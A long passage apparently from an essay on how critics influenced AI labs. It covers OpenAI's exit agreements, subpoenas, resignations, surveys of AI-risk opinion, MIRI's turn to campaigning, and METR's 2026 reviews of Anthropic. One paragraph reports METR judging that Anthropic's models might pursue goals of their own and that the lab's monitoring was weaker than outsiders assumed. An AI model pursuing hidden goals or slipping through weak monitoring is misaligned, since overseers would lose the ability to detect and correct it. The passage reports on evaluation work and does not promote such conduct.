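Agreements like these make silence hard to interpret. Readers of *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* had asked whether everyone at the company signed one, and one reader pointed out that the people who knew most would not be writing critical comments even if they wanted to. Suppose ten people leave a badly run lab, and each has a 30% chance of speaking out. All ten will stay silent only about 3% of the time, so an outsider who hears nothing has good reason to feel reassured. If an agreement cuts each person's chance to 3%, all ten will stay silent about 74% of the time, and their silence is only weak evidence that the lab is well run. These figures are invented, and in practice one person speaking out may encourage others,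 but the agreements could clearly have hidden a lot of criticism.

Jeremy Schlatter worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was only a nonprofit and had no equity it could threaten to take away. He had still promised not to disparage the company and to keep that agreement secret. When OpenAI later released him from the non-disparagement promise, he noticed that the secrecy clause still applied, so he had to ask permission to tell anyone he had been released.

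OpenAI responded quickly once the agreements became public. Altman apologized and said he had not known about the threat to equity. The company said it had never canceled anyone's vested equity, and it restored Kokotajlo's. It also wrote to former staff, either releasing them or saying it did not intend to enforce the clause. Piper was confident that OpenAI had released people widely. She noted that in a few cases OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee, and thought this probably applied to Anthropic's leaders. If so, that may help explain why they revealed so little about their reasons for leaving OpenAI. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained similar terms, and said it would not use them to stop anyone raising safety concerns.

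The agreements probably explain less of the silence than the outcry suggested. Barnes, who had signed one, said she never worried about losing money and had assumed it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. Yet she and many other researchers had felt unable to share their criticisms beyond a few people they trusted. She put more weight on ordinary confidentiality, which covered anything they had seen inside a lab, and on the informal ways a lab could punish a critic, such as collaborating less eagerly or making life harder for the critic's friends who still worked there. Many researchers also wanted people to see them as neutral experts, not campaigners, and canceling a contract clause removes none of these reasons for silence.

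Some former employees had already begun to speak out. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). On June 4, Kokotajlo, Hilton and other current and former lab employees published an open letter on the right to warn the public. They asked companies to drop bans on criticism about risk, support open criticism, and let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who made confidential information public after those other routes had failed. The four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously.

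Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, thought the last request was a serious mistake. He argued that people at the labs had always been free to voice worries about AGI in public, with their leaders' support, as long as they kept confidential information private. He feared that colleagues would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if those researchers might publish what they heard. Amanda Askell of Anthropic answered that product staff there included her in launch discussions knowing she might delay a launch. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial.

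Achiam had a point about trust, but he overstated how free employees had been. Employees can't tell the public what it most needs to know if they may discuss the end of the world in general terms but not whether their company is breaking its own safety promises.

### Subpoenas and resignations

Until 2025, outsiders with no ties to the labs faced little legal risk from them. That year OpenAI, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticized it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a very small group that campaigned for AI regulation in California, said in October that a sheriff's deputy had served him with one at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had asked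 him for a list of nearly everyone his group had talked to about the company's restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case by filing a brief, and that it was natural to ask whether Musk was paying for the campaign. Calvin said Musk wasn't. The question was fair for some recipients. The Future of Life Institute also received a subpoena, according to NBC News, and Musk had funded its first research grants. But OpenAI could have found out who funded these groups without asking for their conversations with its former employees. Achiam, by then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that this didn't seem great, and that saying so was possibly a risk to his whole career.

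Both men went on criticizing OpenAI, which a subpoena doesn't forbid. But a small nonprofit has to spend time and pay lawyers to respond to one, and former employees may hesitate to talk to a group if a court might order it to hand over its messages.

Open criticism from inside the labs became much louder in 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training large models there and at OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). Coxon opened his post by accusing both companies of acting irresponsibly and "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The post had 104 million views by the next day, according to Hopkins's *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (2026).

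According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he thought the risk from current models was low. He was giving his own opinion, not the company's, but in 2015 the head of an independent group that criticized labs had published nothing nearly as gloomy about a lab he didn't work for.

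By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had endorsed the 2024 letter, urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier labs.

Bengio's advice would leave a lab with no doubters, as the 2021 case for silence had warned. Those who left could speak more freely, though confidentiality would still prevent them from discussing much of what they knew. The labs would lose people like Askell, who can delay a launch because they work inside the lab. Hubinger avoided choosing between leaving and staying silent, at least for a while, by agreeing with Coxon in public while still working at Anthropic.

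## What criticism changed in the labs and in the safety community

Outside critics got some of what they asked for between 2015 and 2022, though it is rarely clear that the labs acted because of them. On the four tests of influence, the six cases compare as follows:

| Demand | Reached the people who decide? | Conduct moved? | Lab gave it as a reason? | Another sufficient reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
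| Publish less, 2015–18 | Yes | Yes, slowly | Thanked unnamed outsiders | Money and rivalry with Google |
| Give safety more weight (board seat), 2017 | Yes | Not visibly | No | Safety-minded staff |
| Open GPT-2 to researchers, 2019 | Probably | Yes, in steps | In general terms | Others were building copies |
| Stop scaling up and showing others how, 2020–21 | Probably, through staff | One paper came out months late | Cited worry about AGI, no critic | Staff had the same worry |
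| Set up closed research groups, 2021 | Researchers only | No public sign | No | None needed |
| Publish an alignment plan, 2022 | Probably | Yes, within about three months | No | Publicity after ChatGPT |

The labs largely met the demands to publish less, to release GPT-2 and to publish alignment plans, all of which required little sacrifice. A lab that publishes less also keeps its results from competitors. OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2, so it lost no sales by releasing it. A few people can write an alignment plan in a few weeks, and the company can revise it at any time.

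No lab met the hardest demand, which was to stop training larger models. Keeping research groups closed would have been easier, but labs that attracted researchers by letting them publish would have lost some of their appeal. Critics also disagreed about how much OpenAI should publish. Scott Alexander wanted it to publish less and the Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted it to publish more, so almost any decision it made would have satisfied some of its critics.

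When a concession costs a lab little, it is hard to tell whether critics brought it about. Suppose a lab has a 90% chance of adopting a profitable policy if it ignores its critics and a 95% chance if it listens to them. Adopting the policy then raises the odds that it listened by only about 6%. If the policy is expensive and the chances are 5% and 20%, adopting it quadruples the odds. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why one expensive concession would be stronger evidence of critics' influence than several inexpensive ones.

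Among the concessions, the delay to the GPT-3 paper comes closest to a sacrifice, because another lab might have published first. But it also gave OpenAI more time to prepare the service it began selling that summer. In 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured, a much larger sacrifice. Fortune reported the next year that the team never got it.

Important people heard the critics. Alexander's essay reached OpenAI's founders in January 2016, and Nate Soares commented on a draft by Sam Altman seven years later. But Connor Leahy, a student with a single weak model, is the only developer known to have dropped a plan because a critic persuaded him.

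### Surveys of opinion

If the critics mostly changed minds among people already worried about AI, surveys of those people might show it. In May 2021, Bensinger put two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk (*"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, 2021). He asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

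Forty-four people answered, about 38% of those surveyed. Their mean answers were roughly 30% to the first question and 40% to the second, and the medians were 20% and 30%. One person put both at about 2%, and another gave 98% and 96%.

Bensinger's survey doesn't show whether people at labs were less worried than people outside them, because only 27 people named an employer. Five of them worked at MIRI, and none named DeepMind. Bensinger colored his chart by employer but gave no averages for each, and they would have meant little for such small groups. One safety researcher at OpenAI answered the two questions with 25% and 30%. At least five people at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) gave about 10% to the first question, and a sixth gave 20%.

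The 73 people who did not answer are a bigger problem. If 22 of the 44 respondents gave at least 20% to the first question, the share who would give that answer among everyone Bensinger asked could be anywhere from 19% to 81%. He warned that some respondents knew that he worked at MIRI and that he thought the risk was high, which may have influenced their answers.

In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organizations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, would give more than a 10% chance of a disaster like the one in his first question. In 2021 only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did. Bensinger thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but also that his prediction may have been wrong from the start. If the field did change, its typical member became less worried while MIRI was warning that things were getting worse. One possible reason is that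 the field was growing and newcomers were more hopeful.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) got lower estimates than Bensinger's survey of the same community. It was sent to 135 safety and governance researchers in August 2020, and 75 (56%) replied. The organizations it listed did not include OpenAI or DeepMind. Respondents put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 23% on average, with a median of 10%. The question covered catastrophes from any cause involving AI, so it should have drawn higher answers than Bensinger's narrower questions.

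The two surveys reached different people, and a higher response rate may have brought in more people who were less worried. Bensinger's wording was also ambiguous. One of his respondents pointed out that "drastically less than it could have been" could describe a future that was far better than the present but could have been better still. Because the methods differed so much, the gap between the surveys' results can't measure a change in opinion over nine months. Bensinger described his survey as a one-off, so there is no second result from the same group for comparison.

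The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers in general, most of whom don't work on safety, several times since 2016. For its third survey, in 2023, it contacted about 20,000 people and got nearly 2,800 responses. Half of the respondents gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In the 2016 survey, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was also 5%. If these medians are right, the typical AI researcher's estimate hardly changed during the years when critics were most active.

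Some people refused to take part because of what the survey asked. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them assumed the viewpoint of people who fear an AI apocalypse. AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses whether skeptics might have quit partway through. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and the medians would still be 5% even if those who dropped out were all the least concerned. This calculation doesn't cover people like Dietterich, who never started.

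The evidence about a few individuals is better. After months of debate, Richard Ngo of OpenAI moved about 15% of the way toward Eliezer Yudkowsky's position, and eight DeepMind researchers accepted much of Yudkowsky's technical case while rejecting his strategy. Some of the remaining disagreement was about how to think about the future. In the closing discussion on MIRI's conversations, Rohin Shah of DeepMind said he considered a range of possible futures and was confused about why anyone would aspire to reason from one main storyline. Soares answered that people who imagine features of the future separately may combine ones that can't go together, like someone who claims to picture a number that is both even and odd. People who differ on this can hear the same arguments for years and still give very different probabilities.

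### Career advice

Critics could also affect a lab by persuading people not to work there. The careers organization 80,000 Hours was well placed to do this, since many people who worry about AI follow its advice. By October 2022, it had not settled whether people should take jobs that advance AI capabilities. It published conflicting anonymous answers from people in the field that month and continued to list OpenAI's vacancies.

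In 2024, critics asked 80,000 Hours to stop listing OpenAI jobs on its job board. Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied that it had already cut its OpenAI listings to jobs directly on safety or security. 80,000 Hours had lost some confidence in OpenAI after that spring's news, which included the exit agreements and the breakup of the Superalignment team. This was a real change, but OpenAI's own conduct prompted it, rather than nine years of essays about openness and AI races.

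There is also no good evidence of how many people turned down lab jobs because of the critics, because people who do so rarely announce it. The labs never had much trouble hiring. Some safety researchers made careers of examining the labs from outside. Beth Barnes, who had passed Bensinger's survey to her colleagues at OpenAI in 2021, went on to run METR, and Ajeya Cotra moved there from Open Philanthropy.

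### Did the warnings bring AGI closer?

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

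The claim about DeepMind is the best supported. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to Peter Thiel, who became one of its first major investors. Hassabis might have found the money elsewhere, but very few investors wanted to fund AGI research at the time.

Altman co-founded OpenAI, so his statements are also good evidence of what motivated its founders. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. That May he told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. The warnings gave OpenAI's founders a motive, but they acted on it because they also believed AGI was coming anyway. That belief did not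 necessarily follow from MIRI's writings, and Altman had recommended Bostrom's book rather than Yudkowsky's essays.

It is hard to believe that Yudkowsky did more to speed up AGI than everyone who designed the neural networks and chips that the labs depend on. Altman also had an interest in saying so, since it made one of his harshest critics partly responsible for the work that critic opposed. Altman's remark is decent evidence that fear of AGI helped to start two labs, but poor evidence of how much sooner AGI will arrive as a result.

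Anthropic's early funding is stronger evidence, and it doesn't depend on Altman's word. Jaan Tallinn, a longtime donor to MIRI, led its first funding round, which raised $124 million. About $500 million of the $580 million that Anthropic raised in 2022 came from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was also a large donor to work on AI risk. Most of Anthropic's first $704 million therefore came from people who took the critics' warnings seriously. They could reasonably hope that a careful lab at the frontier would make the others more careful. But if a third leading lab made the race worse, Anthropic was a harmful result of the warnings.

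Nobody has a good estimate of how many months the warnings sped up AI development. The closest figure is Ben Cottier's guess that GPT-3 sped up language model work at DeepMind and Google by about six months. Even if OpenAI would not have existed without the warnings, other labs might have done some of the same work.

### MIRI turns from research to campaigning

MIRI had hoped to work out how to align AGI before anyone built it. In late 2020 it concluded that its main research was going too slowly, and in December 2022 Rob Bensinger wrote that MIRI knew of no research direction, its own or anyone else's, that offered significant hope. In March 2023 Yudkowsky published an essay in Time calling for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that governments should be willing to enforce the ban by bombing data centers that violated it.

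MIRI as a whole followed in January 2024, putting policy work first, public communication second and research third. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. Yudkowsky and Soares made this case to general readers in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

In September 2021 Yudkowsky resisted the idea of frightening the public, partly because he feared it would obstruct the one project able to use a breakthrough. That worry mattered less once MIRI stopped expecting a breakthrough in time. After ChatGPT's release, millions of people were also thinking about powerful AI whether or not MIRI spoke to them, and MIRI found the public and policymakers more willing to listen than it had expected.

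MIRI turned to governments, which can force a lab to stop, mainly because it had lost confidence in its own research. The change also suggests that MIRI doubted it could persuade the labs. If it had expected Altman or Hassabis to stop when they heard a good enough argument, it would have kept most of its effort on them. In December 2022, MIRI was still asking Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans. Less than four months later, its co-founder wanted a ban on the systems they intended to build.

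### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR, which began as a team at Paul Christiano's nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, instead asks labs to let it examine their models and internal evidence. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes METR's early 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and covers the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally. In 2022, by contrast, MIRI had to guess whether Anthropic had an alignment plan.

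METR remained critical even when it had access. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report, but its own tests of the model reassured it, as did the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

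In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report of August 2026. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples in the internal report that were missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

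METR saw much more for its November assessment. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

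METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Scores on an index combining many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, this means that Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

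METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately, which critics without access to the private version of its report could not do. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it put the figure just below two and thought a higher one plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was not false, but "roughly two" would have given readers a better idea of what the company believed.

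The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It cited its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not observations of current ones. METR may well have hastened this announcement, but Anthropic had the same data and could have reached the conclusion alone.

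The assessment seems to have changed some outsiders' minds as well. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observed that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up, although people inside the labs had been describing one for some time. Eleven weeks with internal data apparently persuaded the team more than the insiders' public statements had.

Readers still had to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could list what was removed but could not publish it. The missing material included some measures of progress during development, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. Anthropic had removed nothing from the October review, but that review drew on much less evidence.

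Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended the redactions on these grounds and acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Critics had made the same argument against the paper on scaling laws that he helped write at OpenAI in 2020, which they blamed for showing other labs how to advance. Bostrom had thought labs should share their risk analysis as long as it didn't give away much else, but the best evidence of how fast AI is speeding up research also shows other developers how to speed it up.

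Some critics doubted that METR could restrain Anthropic at all. In September, Dario Amodei had promised ongoing, employee-like access to a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shared a research center with some lab employees. Gyges thought the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

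Parts of the November assessment support Gyges. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, a balance that critics had cared about since OpenAI's launch. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Bot Mutiny also noted that one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. In METR's favor, it took no payment, had the team member's work reviewed by a colleague without that conflict, and published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic.

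In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, raised a more basic objection to relying on private judgment. Nobody has a settled method yet for measuring whether people might lose control of AI, so an evaluator can't check a company's figures against an accepted standard, as an accountant would. Researchers have to develop that standard by arguing over the evidence, and they can't do that if only a few of them have seen it.

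Mowshowitz was willing to accept the redactions if Anthropic would not have allowed the investigation without them, but suggested that Congress subpoena the company for the full report. On November 27 a committee of the British House of Commons wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.
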